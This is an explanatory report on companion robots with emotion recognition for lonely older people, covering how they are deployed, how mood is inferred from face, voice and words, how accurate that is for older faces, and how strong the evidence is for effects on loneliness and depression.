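# Emotion-recognising companion robots for older people: effects on loneliness and depression, and how good the evidence is

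## Which companion robots are given to isolated older people, and what are they meant to change?

A companion robot is a physical device built to interact socially with its user by talking, moving like a pet or both. Public agencies now give these robots to older people who live alone, hoping to reduce loneliness and depression. Some are furry animals that purr or wriggle when stroked. Others hold a conversation, and a few of these use emotion-recognition software, which estimates a person's emotional state from signals such as facial expression, voice or words so that the robot can adjust its replies. In WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023), Greg Olsen, acting director of the New York State Office for the Aging, reported a 95 percent reduction in loneliness from his agency's robot programme. Readers can't judge that figure without knowing who received the robots,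 what the robots do and how the change was measured.

### Loneliness, isolation and depression

Loneliness is the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of what they want. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) point out in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that the shortfall can be in the quality of relationships as well as their number. Social isolation means having few contacts, which an outsider can count, and an isolated person may not feel lonely. Murayama and Takase (2025) measured the two separately in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, which tested a Japanese robot in and around Tokyo. They gave participants a loneliness questionnaire and added up how many times a month each person met or phoned friends, neighbours and relatives.

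People report depressive symptoms, such as low mood, loss of interest and poor sleep, on a questionnaire. A clinician diagnoses depression, normally after an interview, if they judge that the symptoms are numerous, lasting and disabling enough to be a disorder and that grief, illness or medication does not explain them better.

Two users of ElliQ, the robot New York chose, show that isolation, loneliness and depression do not always occur together. For *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*, Fry (2023) interviewed Marie Defrancesco, who was 82 and lived in senior housing with friends around her, so she was not badly isolated by a count of contacts. But she had felt alone and cried every night since her sister's death six years earlier. This is loneliness and possibly a depressive symptom, though only a clinician could have said whether she had depression.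 Martha Lipham, whom WAMC interviewed in Elmira, used a wheelchair and had found her new surroundings hard to like. After her ElliQ arrived, she skipped bingo night to stay in and talk to it, which may well have eased her loneliness that evening but also reduced her contact with other people.

The gap between living alone and feeling lonely also appears in groups. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 users of a South Korean robot doll. Although 93 percent of them lived alone, their average loneliness score at the start was 44, below the scale's midpoint of 50.

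### How researchers score them

That scale was the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) Loneliness Scale. The standard version has 20 items. Respondents rate how often each one applies to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (always), so totals run from 20 to 80, with higher totals indicating greater loneliness. The New York screening that WAMC described includes two of these items: how often people feel that nobody really knows them well, and how often they feel close to no one any more. The full scale has no agreed cut-off above which a person counts as lonely. Researchers often recruit participants using a three-item short form. Murayama and Takase scored it from 3 to 12 and admitted people who scored 6 or above. That threshold is fairly low, since someone who answers "rarely" to all three questions would qualify if the short form offers the same four answers as the full scale.

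The short form of the Geriatric Depression Scale (GDS) has 15 yes-or-no questions on matters such as boredom, helplessness and satisfaction with life. It largely leaves out physical complaints that age and illness can cause without depression. Ten questions score a point for "yes" and five for "no", so totals range from 0 to 15. Clinicians commonly follow up scores above 5. Jung and colleagues used a stricter cutoff of 10, at which depression is almost always present according to earlier guidance. They called people who scored 10 or more "high risk" rather than depressed because the GDS is a screening tool, not a diagnostic test.

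The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) covers the nine symptoms that psychiatrists use to define major depression, including disturbed sleep, changed appetite and thoughts of death. Respondents rate each symptom from 0 to 3 by how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks, for a total between 0 and 27. A score of 10 is the usual screening cut-off. Jung and colleagues treat 10 to 14 as a mixed group and 15 or more as usually indicating major depression.

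Screening and diagnosis can give very different counts. At the start of the Hyodol study, 92 of the 278 participants were in the GDS high-risk group. Researchers also interviewed participants by video, and an old-age psychiatrist then saw selected ones; 14 were diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since the psychiatrist did not see everyone. But the 14 had an average starting GDS score of 9.3, just under the high-risk line, so the high-risk group did not include all of them. Cut-offs also magnify small changes, since one different answer can take a person from 10 to 9 and out of the high-risk group.

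ElliQ's maker used the seven-item Companion Robot Impact Scale instead of the established questionnaires, which Broadbent and colleagues describe as too complex for the setting. The robot itself presents the scale to the user after at least 30 days in the home.

### How studies estimate an effect

Jung and colleagues ran a before-and-after study, measuring one group at the start and again about six months later. There was no comparison group, so the result includes every change over those months, whether or not the robot caused it. A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance to the intervention or to a comparison condition. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, and outside events such as a change of season affect both. Murayama and Takase randomised 73 people and followed them for four weeks. Loneliness on the UCLA scale fell by 3.7 points among those with the robot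 and by 0.6 among those without. The estimated effect of the robot is the difference, 3.1 points, whereas a before-and-after study of the robot group alone would have given an estimate of 3.7.

To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the difference in average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result is a standardised effect size, called Cohen's d or, with a small correction for sample size, Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Jung and colleagues found that the average UCLA score fell from 44.0 to 41.3. The standard deviation was a little under 10, so g was 0.29.

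A 95 percent confidence interval shows the uncertainty that comes from measuring only a sample. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the Hyodol figure is 0.17 to 0.40. The interval for the Tokyo trial is 0.4 to 5.9 points, which excludes zero but includes benefits too small for anyone to notice. Confidence intervals don't account for bias, so the Hyodol interval shows how precisely the team measured a change in loneliness, but not whether the doll caused it.

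### The robots and what they do

For years, research on companion robots for older people dealt mainly with robotic pets such as PARO, a furry seal. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) explains that talking robots were limited because their software could not sustain an open conversation. Developers relied on fixed rules or on the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person controls a robot that appears to act alone. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can produce text on any topic, have removed much of that limit. The table covers the robots that matter most for the evidence on loneliness and depression.

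| Robot and maker | Form | Sensors | Does it infer emotion? | Does a person take part in its replies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliQ (Intuition Robotics, Israel) | Lamp-like tabletop unit with a touch screen; talks | Camera, microphone | Yes: sentiment analysis is one input among several | No |
| Hyodol (Hyodol, South Korea) | Soft doll in the shape of a young grandchild; talks | Touch and motion sensors, microphones | Asks about mood every day and records the answer | No, but welfare workers can see the records |
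| Ryan (DreamFace Technologies, US) | Head and torso with an animated face; talks | Camera, microphone | Yes: from facial expression and words, in its research version | No |
| BOCCO emo (Yukai Engineering, Japan) | Small tabletop figure; talks | Microphone | In the Tokyo trial, human operators judged it from messages | Yes: operators write replies, and relatives can send messages |
| Pepper (SoftBank Robotics, Japan) | Child-sized humanoid on wheels with a tablet; talks | Cameras, microphones, touch sensors | Can do so from face and voice; depends on the software in use | Varies between studies |
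| LOVOT (Groove X, Japan) | Warm, soft body on wheels; makes sounds without words | Cameras, microphones, touch sensors | Has no spoken replies to adjust | No |
| PARO (AIST, Japan) | Furry baby seal; moves and cries | Touch, light and sound sensors | No | No |
| Joy for All pets (Ageless Innovation, US) | Furry toy cat or dog | Simple touch and motion sensors | No | No |

ElliQ is the talking robot that American agencies have adopted most visibly, and its emotion recognition appears modest in published descriptions. Broadbent and colleagues, who include Dor Skuler, a co-founder of the company that makes ElliQ, write that an algorithm decides when to start a conversation and what to suggest, based on the user's behaviour and past preferences, the context of the day, and sentiment analysis, which estimates from words alone whether a statement is positive, neutral or negative. They write that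 the camera instead senses what is going on around the robot so that it can speak first. How much the sentiment estimate changes what ElliQ says is not public. Irfan and colleagues note that the software is proprietary and that outsiders cannot tell how it learns from users.

Advertising for ElliQ also describes it as empathetic. New York's 2022 announcement, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *New York State Office for the Aging Will Deliver Robotic Care Companions* (2022), called it "the first-ever proactive and empathetic care companion". The sign-up page for a newer scheme, Intuition Robotics' *Washington State DSHS introduces ElliQ*, advertises "personalized, empathetic, and proactive assistance". The developers have documented functions that match "proactive" and "personalized". ElliQ starts conversations several times a day, which surprised or annoyed some users, and it stores what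 people tell it and changes its suggestions accordingly. "Empathetic" does not correspond to a separate function. It may refer to the sentiment analysis, or just to the friendly tone of the scripted lines.

Much of Hyodol's warmth is scripted. *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (AFP, published by Geo News, 2026) reports that Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company, interviewed older people and wrote lines for a grandchild who would love its users unconditionally. In one of the first, the doll greets someone coming home by saying it has waited all day. The doll can say this without estimating the user's mood. The mood data that Jung and colleagues describe come from a daily check-in, which also covers pain, meals, medication and sleep. Asking people how they feel is different from inferring it, and possibly more reliable.

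In the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo, participants left voice messages, and trained operators working in shifts around the clock wrote sympathetic replies that the robot spoke aloud. Software handled only the preset reminders, quizzes and morning and evening activities. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day. The trial used no emotion recognition software, so its findings on loneliness are about human attention delivered through a robot.

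The makers also differ in how they expect their robots to help. Broadbent and colleagues list several ways a robot might reduce loneliness, including providing company itself, prompting contact between people nearby, and hosting video calls. Hyodol's designers based its prompts about meals, exercise and medicine on behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that gets people to keep up and monitor worthwhile activities. None of these approaches requires a robot to recognise emotion. Intuition Robotics sells ElliQ as a consumer device and does not intend it to detect, diagnose or treat any medical condition.

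The products keep changing. Hyodol now converses through ChatGPT as well as its scripts. ElliQ's developers had added a generative-AI painting feature by 2024, and they update the software every three to four weeks, so the robot changes slightly over the course of a long study. Language models also bring their own faults. When Irfan and colleagues let older adults talk to a robot running one, they saw frequent interruptions, superficial and repetitive conversation, and confusion over outdated or wrong information.

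### How New York and other US states place them

New York's programme began in May 2022, when the state Office for the Aging announced that it would place ElliQ with more than 800 residents. The office works with 59 county agencies on ageing, whose case managers decide which clients might benefit, according to Government Technology. Mary Reedy of the Dutchess County office told WAMC that her staff ask about loneliness and isolation, consult any caregivers, and rule out people with Alzheimer's disease or other dementia. Skuler said the company has little formal influence over who gets a robot.

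Olsen told Fry that the agency's average client is a low-income woman of 83 with four to ten chronic conditions. Olsen also told Mountain Lake PBS, a public television station, that the robots are supposed to go to people in their own homes, not to residents of senior communities. Lipham and Defrancesco both lived in housing for older people, so local staff evidently apply that rule loosely. A user also needs Wi-Fi and, as of March 2026, enough English to talk to the device, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026). These conditions exclude some of the most isolated people in the state, and findings from New York's users may not apply to them.

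The state pays for the robots. WAMC put the cost at $1.4 million over two years, or about $1,700 a robot if that covers all 834 that the agency planned to place. Private buyers in 2023 paid $250 plus $30 a month. Recipients get the robot on a free lease and set it up themselves by plugging it in and connecting it to the Wi-Fi, after which a spoken tutorial starts. The company runs a telephone helpline, but Broadbent and colleagues concluded from experience that programmes also need technicians who can visit. When a user dies or gives up the robot, it goes back to the company, which wipes the data and prepares it for the next person.

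Users have a say in who receives information from ElliQ. Intuition Robotics' guide for New York case managers, *Recruiting Clients*, promises that the company will share nothing unless the user instructs it to. Skuler gave Fry the example of sending daily vital signs to a doctor. But by accepting the terms of service, users also allow the company to pass data to research partners. Clinicians had no time for daily data on dozens of patients, so the developers designed a one-week summary that a patient can choose to share. ElliQ does not call the emergency services automatically, but it can prompt the user to contact a relative or carer. When 84-year-old Dorothy Elicati fell and called out, it dialled her neighbour and then her daughter.

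New York had placed just over 300 ElliQ robots by September 2023, and about 750 out of some 900 by March 2026, according to an Associated Press figure reported by Hoodline. The same agency began giving out robotic pets in 2018, four years before ElliQ, and has placed 27,000 of them, roughly 36 for every ElliQ. These pets, which have no emotion recognition, are the companion robots an isolated New Yorker is most likely to own.

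Elsewhere in the country, ElliQ is moving from pilot projects into regular health funding. In March 2026 its maker announced its first statewide offering under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, in Washington (Intuition Robotics, *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients*, 2026). The state has since authorised a reimbursement code for the robot (Fierce Healthcare, *Intuition Robotics*). Recipients there must be enrolled in one of two programmes of long-term care at home (Open Minds, *Washington State Medicaid Community First Choice Offers ElliQ AI Smart Care Device*), so they qualify through a need for care, whereas New York starts from loneliness. Applicants fill in an online form, a state official confirms that they qualify, and the robot arrives by post.

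Intuition Robotics was still in business in July 2026, when it announced a new member of its advisory board (Intuition Robotics, 2026). By October, ElliQ was in thousands of American homes, according to *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (Sealy Center on Aging, 2026). The center, part of the University of Texas Medical Branch, was then recruiting people aged 65 and over for a state-funded study lasting about eight weeks in their own homes. The center's director, Melissa Morrow, wants to learn how people use the robot and what does not fit into their day.

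### How South Korean municipalities place them

In South Korea, the robots are part of a wider effort to watch over people who live alone. The country recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which someone died alone and was not found for a long time. Some of the devices that local authorities distribute are meant partly to detect signs of such deaths. The authorities therefore usually choose recipients because they live alone, whereas a New York case manager would ask people how they feel.

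The municipality supplies the Hyodol doll. In the rural scheme that Jung and colleagues studied, care staff from local welfare centres brought it into the home and explained how to use it. Participants were 65 or older, lived in areas short of medical services and already received visiting home care. Their average age was 81, nearly nine in ten were women, and half had no formal schooling, so a doll that needs no typing or menus was a sensible choice. As well as the robot, they received video interviews and counselling about their depressive symptoms.

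Hyodol shares information about its users more routinely than happens in New York. Jung and colleagues report that an app sends all of Hyodol's monitoring data to the user's guardians and to local welfare or community centres, so that staff can step in. AFP describes more limited sharing, in which users agree beforehand that recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain may go to their welfare worker, while the company keeps other voice recordings to train its chatbot. On either account, a user who reports low mood when asked in the morning may get a phone call or visit from a person, and any improvement that follows may owe more to that contact than to the doll.

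Counts of the dolls conflict. Hyodol told AFP that around 14,500 were in use in June 2026, including privately owned ones and those in nursing homes. The same month, *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, reported about 500 across 185 local governments. That can hardly be the national total, since a single study enrolled 278 users. The figure may count something narrower or be an error. Hyodol's competitors include Wonderful Platform, which makes a smiling robot, and Mr Mind, which makes similar dolls. *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들… “챗봇 넘어 진짜 돌봄 로봇 필요”* (구, 2026) describes another competitor, Chorongi, a plush care doll that 124 local governments use.

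## How does a robot infer mood from a face, a voice and words?

A robot infers mood by turning camera images and sound into an estimate of how its user feels, which it then uses to choose what to say. Ryan, a talking head and torso from DreamFace Technologies, is a good example because its developers published the formulas, the weights and two scored excerpts of conversation in *Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults* (Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues, 2022). They ran their sessions in 2018, so the system is dated, and many newer robots use a language model for most of this work.

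### Emotion categories and valence

Designers first have to decide what the software should output. One approach, which goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, sorts emotions into categories such as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Another, from James Russell, places them on continuous scales. The main scale, valence, runs from negative to positive, often from -1 to +1. A second, arousal, measures how stirred up a person is and separates excitement from contentment, or anger from gloom.

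Ryan's developers used valence alone. Software can average a single number over time and across signals, which it can't do with labels such as "sad" and "surprised". But the number also leaves out a lot of information. A woman who misses her husband and a woman whom the robot has just interrupted might both score -0.6, although they need very different replies. Loneliness is neither one of Ekman's categories nor a point on the valence scale. Software of this kind estimates whether someone seems cheerful or unhappy at the moment, and a lonely person can seem cheerful.

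### The face

Facial expression recognition means classifying an image of a face by the emotion it appears to show. Ryan's webcam took 10 images a second. A face detector called Viola-Jones located the user's face in each one by scanning for the patterns of light and dark typical of a face. The software then cropped the image to the face, to reduce the effect of the furniture and lighting behind the user, and passed it on as a small image of 64 by 64 pixels.

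The crop then went into a neural network with many layers, of which the early ones extract features of the face and the last gives three probabilities that add up to 1, for a positive, a neutral and a negative expression. One image might get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network had learned from AffectNet, a collection of more than 320,000 faces with labelled expressions, and the developers then tuned it on 44,000 images of people aged 50 and over. The labels record how a face looked to an annotator, and nobody had asked the people in the photographs how they felt, so the network learned to reproduce the annotators' judgements.

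Ryan's software kept only the most likely class and scored it +1, 0 or -1, so a frame that was 51 percent likely to be positive counted as much as one that was 99 percent likely.

A single frame may catch the user blinking or with a hand over the mouth, so Ryan averaged the last 30 frames, which cover three seconds. The frames did not count equally. Frame number *i*, counting from the oldest (1) to the newest (30), had the weight

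w_i = i/465

where 465 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 30, so that the weights add up to 1. The software multiplied each frame's score by its weight and added the results. The newest frame carries 6.5 percent of the total, the oldest 0.2 percent, and the last second as a whole about 55 percent.

Suppose that a user looks neutral throughout and the network misreads the newest frame as negative. The score becomes -0.065. For mirroring expressions, Ryan's software treated scores from -0.1 to +0.1 as neutral, so the user still counts as neutral. If the network misreads the two newest frames, the score is -59/465, or -0.127, and the user counts as unhappy. Smoothing can therefore absorb an error lasting a tenth of a second but not one lasting a fifth. A yawn lasts much longer, so misreading one could still affect the result. Smoothing also can't correct a consistent mistake. If the network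 misreads someone's resting face as negative in every frame, the score stays at -1.

### The voice

Ryan did not use tone of voice. Robots that use it rely on speech emotion recognition, which estimates emotion from how someone speaks. The older method measures features such as pitch, loudness, tempo and roughness in short slices of the recording. It summarises them over the whole utterance, and a classifier trained on labelled recordings estimates the emotion from that summary. Sad speech, for example, tends to be slower, quieter and flatter than happy speech.

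Newer systems use features that a large network has already learned from a great deal of audio. The network converts a recording into a long list of numbers, called a learned speech representation, and a small classifier uses these numbers to label the recording with an emotion. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) compares several such networks, including HuBERT and WavLM, which learn from unlabelled speech; Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model; and Emotion2Vec, which was built specifically for emotion.

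Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, measured how much information about tone Whisper retains, although the model is designed to transcribe words regardless of tone. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered, and trained a simple classifier to name the style from Whisper's internal numbers. They always tested it on a speaker it had not been trained on. The classifier was right about 51 percent of the time with numbers from Whisper's first layer and 83 percent with numbers from the last, where guessing would give 14 percent. Much of the information about tone is therefore available inside the model, at least when speakers perform a style on request, which marks feelings more clearly than people usually do in ordinary conversation.

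### The words

Before a robot can analyse words, it has to judge when the user has finished speaking, and older people often pause for longer than the software expects. *Industry case studies of adapting TTS for smooth interactions* (2026) reports that slower speech from older users led to interruptions and misunderstandings. One of Ryan's users complained, "She interrupted me sometimes." An interruption can also distort the mood estimate. If someone starts to say "I had fun until my son left" and the robot cuts in after "fun", the software analyses only the cheerful part of the sentence.

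Ryan converted speech to text, tidied the punctuation and split the text into sentences. It then passed them to CoreNLP, a free toolkit from Stanford University, which returned a sentiment score between -1 and +1. CoreNLP's sentiment network was trained on 11,855 sentences from film reviews, which are full of explicit praise and blame. Such software could miss a remark like "I haven't left the flat since Tuesday", which a companion robot ought to notice, because it contains no words of praise or blame.

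### Two signals, one score

Abdollahi and colleagues describe a general way of combining signals. The software multiplies each reading by a weight that reflects how far the designers trust it, and adds the results. For Ryan they gave face and words equal weight:

final score = 0.5 × words + 0.5 × face

They chose the equal split after tests in their laboratory and wrote that finding the best weights would take more experiments.

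In the first example, Ryan asked a participant about the experience so far, and the participant called it "very extraordinary". The face scored +0.25 and the words +0.97, which average to a final score of +0.61. The average is a fair summary here because both signals were positive.

In the second example, Ryan had been talking about food and asked a 91-year-old man what the "culinary adventure" had been like. He answered, "I had fun." His words scored +0.75 but his face scored -0.37, a gap of 1.12 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 2. The software averaged the two scores to +0.19, which looks like mild contentment. From the average alone, no later step could distinguish him from a man whose face and words had both scored +0.19. Perhaps he was being polite about a session he had not enjoyed, or the network misread his face. The robot could have asked him, but only if its software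 had kept both scores and compared them.

Abdollahi and colleagues open their paper with an example of this kind of comparison. An imagined nursing-home resident, Katie, tells her robot that she is fine while looking sad, and the robot points out that she isn't smiling. But the published formula would not lead the robot to make that remark. If Katie's words scored +0.5 and her face -0.5, the result would be zero, the same as for someone whose words and face were both neutral.

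Both examples show the arithmetic better than they show its effect on a conversation. Ryan's emotional functions were switched off in the 91-year-old's session, so the software logged his +0.19 but did not act on it. The paper labels the other session "emotion on", but according to its schedule, that participant's group used the unemotional version until the following session.

### From the score to a scripted reply

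Ryan's developers wrote 2,342 questions and answers on 12 topics, enough for more than 90 minutes of conversation. A dialogue manager called Program-R compared what the user said with stored patterns and looked up the matching reply. It also kept track of the previous question so that it could interpret answers such as "yes".

At certain points the script branched according to the user's mood. For example, Ryan asked how playing cards made the user feel, then gave one of three replies. If the score was negative, Ryan said it was sorry to hear that. If it was positive, Ryan said the user seemed content and asked whether they preferred to play alone or with friends. If it was neutral, Ryan asked what made them feel that way. Meanwhile, Ryan's animated face smiled back or looked compassionate. If the script used the same neutral band as the face, a score of +0.19 would have led Ryan to tell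 a man he seemed content when the software had just scored his face as unhappy.

The robot therefore used emotion recognition only to choose between sentences that a person had already written. This limited how much the recognition could help, but also how much harm it could do, because a wrong estimate led to one badly fitting sentence before the conversation moved on.

### Language models without an emotion label

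*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews care robots that use large language models and similar systems. Most of these robots still convert speech to text, but a language model then generates the reply and another program reads it aloud. The model can replace both the sentiment score and the script. Given the remark about not going out since Tuesday, it may well produce a sympathetic question, even though no part of the system has calculated a valence. Some designs add a facial cue or a sentiment score to the model's instructions as a few words of text, which may or may not affect the reply.

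Transcription still loses the tone of voice, so several recent robots send sound directly to the model. Fu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models*, connected a small knitted robot called Blossom to GPT-4o-realtime, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces audio with no text in between. Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen (2026), in *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot*, did something similar with Pepper and let the model request a camera picture when needed. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction*, built a system for the humanoid robot Sophia in which one model receives both the user's speech and the current camera image. In one demonstration, Sophia comforts someone who is nervous about a job interview without using a separate emotion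 classifier.

But a model that receives the tone of voice does not necessarily use it. The audio models that Koduru and colleagues studied have an encoder, which turns sound into numbers, and a language model, which writes the answer. A simple classifier could identify the speaking style from the encoder's output with 82 to 85 percent accuracy, but when the researchers asked three of the models to describe the tone, the answers were right only 20 to 54 percent of the time. One model, Chroma-4B, labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including the whisper and the laugh. The best of the three, Qwen2.5-Omni, recognised 94 percent of whispers but only 30 percent of sad voices. Koduru and colleagues attributed its lead to its training to generate speech as well as text, which requires information about how things sound.

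The problem is worst when tone and words disagree. In *DEAF*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked seven audio models to name the emotional tone of synthetic speech, such as a happy sentence in a depressed voice. Guessing among the four emotions would have been right 25 percent of the time. The best model was right 14.6 percent of the time and GPT-4o-Audio 0.4 percent, because the models tended to name the emotion in the words. Adding a transcript can lower accuracy further. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier set of models on recordings of people saying neutral sentences with different emotions. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 34 percent of the emotions from the recording alone but only 20 percent when it also received a transcript.

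These tests relied heavily on acted or synthetic voices, and newer models may do better. Still, an older person who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice presents the same conflict between words and tone, and makers can't assume that a model that accepts audio can handle it. Fu and colleagues asked 11 students who had talked to Blossom whether its voice adapted to their tone and emotion. The average answer was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, which, with so few students, is not clearly different from the neutral 4.

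### Delay, memory and inspection

The main practical argument for a single model is speed. Studerus and colleagues cite earlier Pepper systems that took between 3.8 and 9 seconds to answer, because the transcriber, the language model and the speech generator each added a delay. People find a delay of one to two seconds acceptable. After a longer silence, a user may well assume that the robot has not heard and start again.

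Replies can still be slow when the steps are merged. Sophia took 5.2 seconds on average. The model took 3.3 seconds of that, and producing speech and matching facial movements took most of the rest. Cheng and colleagues also timed a version that generated the speech and facial movements one after the other, and it took 13.9 seconds. The delay also depends on where the model runs. *Bridging Speech, Emotion, and Motion* (2026) found that a model running on the robot began its answers about 52 percent sooner than one reached over the internet, even with an ideal connection.

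Robots' memory has changed more than their speed. Ryan's score covered three seconds of facial expression and one utterance. Newer robots can store what a user tells them and bring it up days later. Dor Skuler's company told AgeTech Collaborative (2023) that if a user mentions a sore ankle to ElliQ, the software classifies the remark, stores it in a "memory cell" and returns to it later. The 28 older Swedish speakers in workshops with Irfan and colleagues wanted a robot to remember what they told it, including relatives' names and ages, but they also wanted to be able to delete what it had learned.

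Cheng and colleagues switched off Sophia's memory to test what it adds. Twenty people rated how well the replies fitted with what had come earlier, and the average fell from 4.3 to 3.3 out of 5. When they removed the camera image, ratings of the replies' appropriateness fell further, from 4.3 to 2.9. Neither test was specifically about emotion, but a robot that has stored the date of a husband's death can ask his widow about it on the anniversary, whatever her expression.

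It is now harder to work out why a robot responded as it did. When Ryan offered sympathy, an engineer could look up the face score, the word score and the branch of the script, and check the sum by hand. A language model that takes in sound and images produces no such scores. Developers can keep the recording and the reply, and the Pepper framework also displays each action the model requests, such as moving the head or taking a picture. These records show what the model received and did, but not how much a sad voice influenced the reply.

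A model can contain information about tone without making much use of it in its answers. Koduru and colleagues could recover the speaking style from every layer of Qwen2-Audio's language model with nearly 80 percent accuracy, yet its answers about tone depended almost entirely on the words. Playing the same sentence in several tones and seeing whether the reply changes is therefore more informative than looking inside the model. Studerus and colleagues note that developers also lose some control over the wording when they use models that work directly with speech. They kept an option to transcribe first, which can work better for dialects such as Swiss German.

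### Tracking mood over weeks

Besides using mood to choose its next reply, a robot that stays in the home can collect information over weeks, the timescale on which depressive symptoms develop. Hyodol asks about mood every day. *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) reports that ElliQ now monitors shifts in sleep, mood and daily activity and can alert relatives or clinicians, which its maker compares to a car's "check engine" light. ElliQ also uses conversation, for instance about a trip to the market, to estimate how well someone manages everyday tasks. The company gives no formula for combining these inputs.

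ElliQ also uses moment-to-moment signals, but to decide when and how to approach the user. In *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics* (Wessling, 2025), Skuler says the software combines many signals into a confidence score for whether it is a good time to engage. Depending on the score, the robot may turn and start talking, or just show something on its screen or switch on a light.

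Long-term tracking compares people with their own past. If a woman who usually rates her mood 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 each morning averages 3 over two weeks, the change deserves attention, even if 3 is normal for her neighbour. The comparison also cancels errors that stay constant. If software always scores her face 0.3 too low, the difference between two scores will still be right. But new glasses, a different lamp or a software update could change the error, and that could look like a change in mood.

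Averaging many readings also reduces random errors. In *Feasibility of Embedded Photoplethysmography Sensing in Short-Duration Tactile Interactions With Pocket-Sized Robots*, Datta and Frederiksen (2026) measured heart rate with a sensor inside a small hand-held robot. The average across 26 people, mostly in their twenties, was within 5 beats a minute of the average from a worn sensor, but single readings fell into the right one of three broad zones only 48 percent of the time. Heart rate is not a measure of mood, but averaging reduces random errors in mood readings in the same way, so a robot that often misjudges a person's mood at a given moment might still detect that they have had a bad month.

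Usage logs are harder to interpret than answers to a direct question. Fewer conversations with the robot could mean low mood, boredom with the device or a visit from a daughter. More conversations are not always a good sign either. When Martha Lipham skipped bingo to talk to her ElliQ, a log would have shown her as more engaged. Missing answers are also a problem, because people may stop answering the morning question just when they feel worst.

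When a robot asks people how they feel, they may have a reason to answer inaccurately, a weakness that a camera does not have. Users of Hyodol agree that their welfare worker may see their answers, so they have a reason to say the day is going badly if they want a phone call, or that all is well if they fear a move to a nursing home.

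## How accurately can these methods read older people?

Emotion recognition is less accurate for older people than for younger ones. Its accuracy also depends on what the software estimates: the expression someone shows, the emotion they feel at that moment, their mood over several weeks, or whether they are lonely or depressed. Good accuracy on one of these does not imply good accuracy on another.

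A widow may smile at her robot out of politeness while feeling sad on the anniversary of her husband's death. Software that labels her expression "happy" has classified the expression correctly but has not identified her feeling. Her sadness that day is also weak evidence of her mood over the rest of the month. A month of low mood could come from pain or a new medicine, and she could be cheerful on most days and still be lonely. Researchers therefore need a different standard for each estimate: observers' labels for the expression, her own report for the feeling, repeated reports for her mood, and a questionnaire or clinical interview for loneliness or depression.

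Errors also build up from one step to the next. For example, software with only two labels, positive and negative, might classify 80 percent of expressions correctly, while a user's expression matches her feeling 60 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the software would be right about her feeling 56 percent of the time, because both steps would be right in 48 percent of cases and two errors would cancel out in another 8 percent.

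### Expressions on older faces

Much of the evidence comes from FACES, a set of 2,052 studio photographs in which 171 adults aged 19 to 80 posed six expressions. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, ran five freely available models on these photographs. All five were less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. The most accurate model fell from 92 to 78 percent and the least accurate from 62 to 47. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, but by only 8.6 points, and older raters had no advantage with faces of their own age.

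The models' mistakes depended on their training data. Two models were trained on AffectNet, the collection also used to train Ryan's face network, and three on RAF-DB, another set of faces from the internet. The table shows the change in accuracy from younger to older faces, in percentage points. It leaves out surprise, which was not an option for the human raters.

| Who or what judged the faces | Neutral | Sadness | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Happiness |
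|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | -11.3 | -12.8 | -11.4 | -13.1 | -1.9 | -1.1 |
| AffectNet models | -60.7 | -10.5 | +2.2 | -1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAF-DB models | -9.7 | -1.3 | -18.7 | -30.5 | -37.3 | -0.3 |

The AffectNet models labelled 62 percent of older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. A robot that sorts expressions into positive, neutral and negative would often make the same mistake and classify neutral faces as negative, because a face is at rest most of the time. Ambiguous photographs explain only part of these errors, because the models still got 56 percent wrong among the older people's neutral faces that at least 90 percent of raters recognised as neutral.

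Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, found the same weakness in three other networks that they trained on AffectNet. They scored the networks with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when software misses an expression or reports one that isn't there. The scores were 0.83 to 0.84 for adults under 60 and 0.73 to 0.75 for people over 60, with the largest drop on neutral faces. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a systematic review, describes a 2021 test of four commercial products whose "angry" and "neutral" labels were less often correct for older people.

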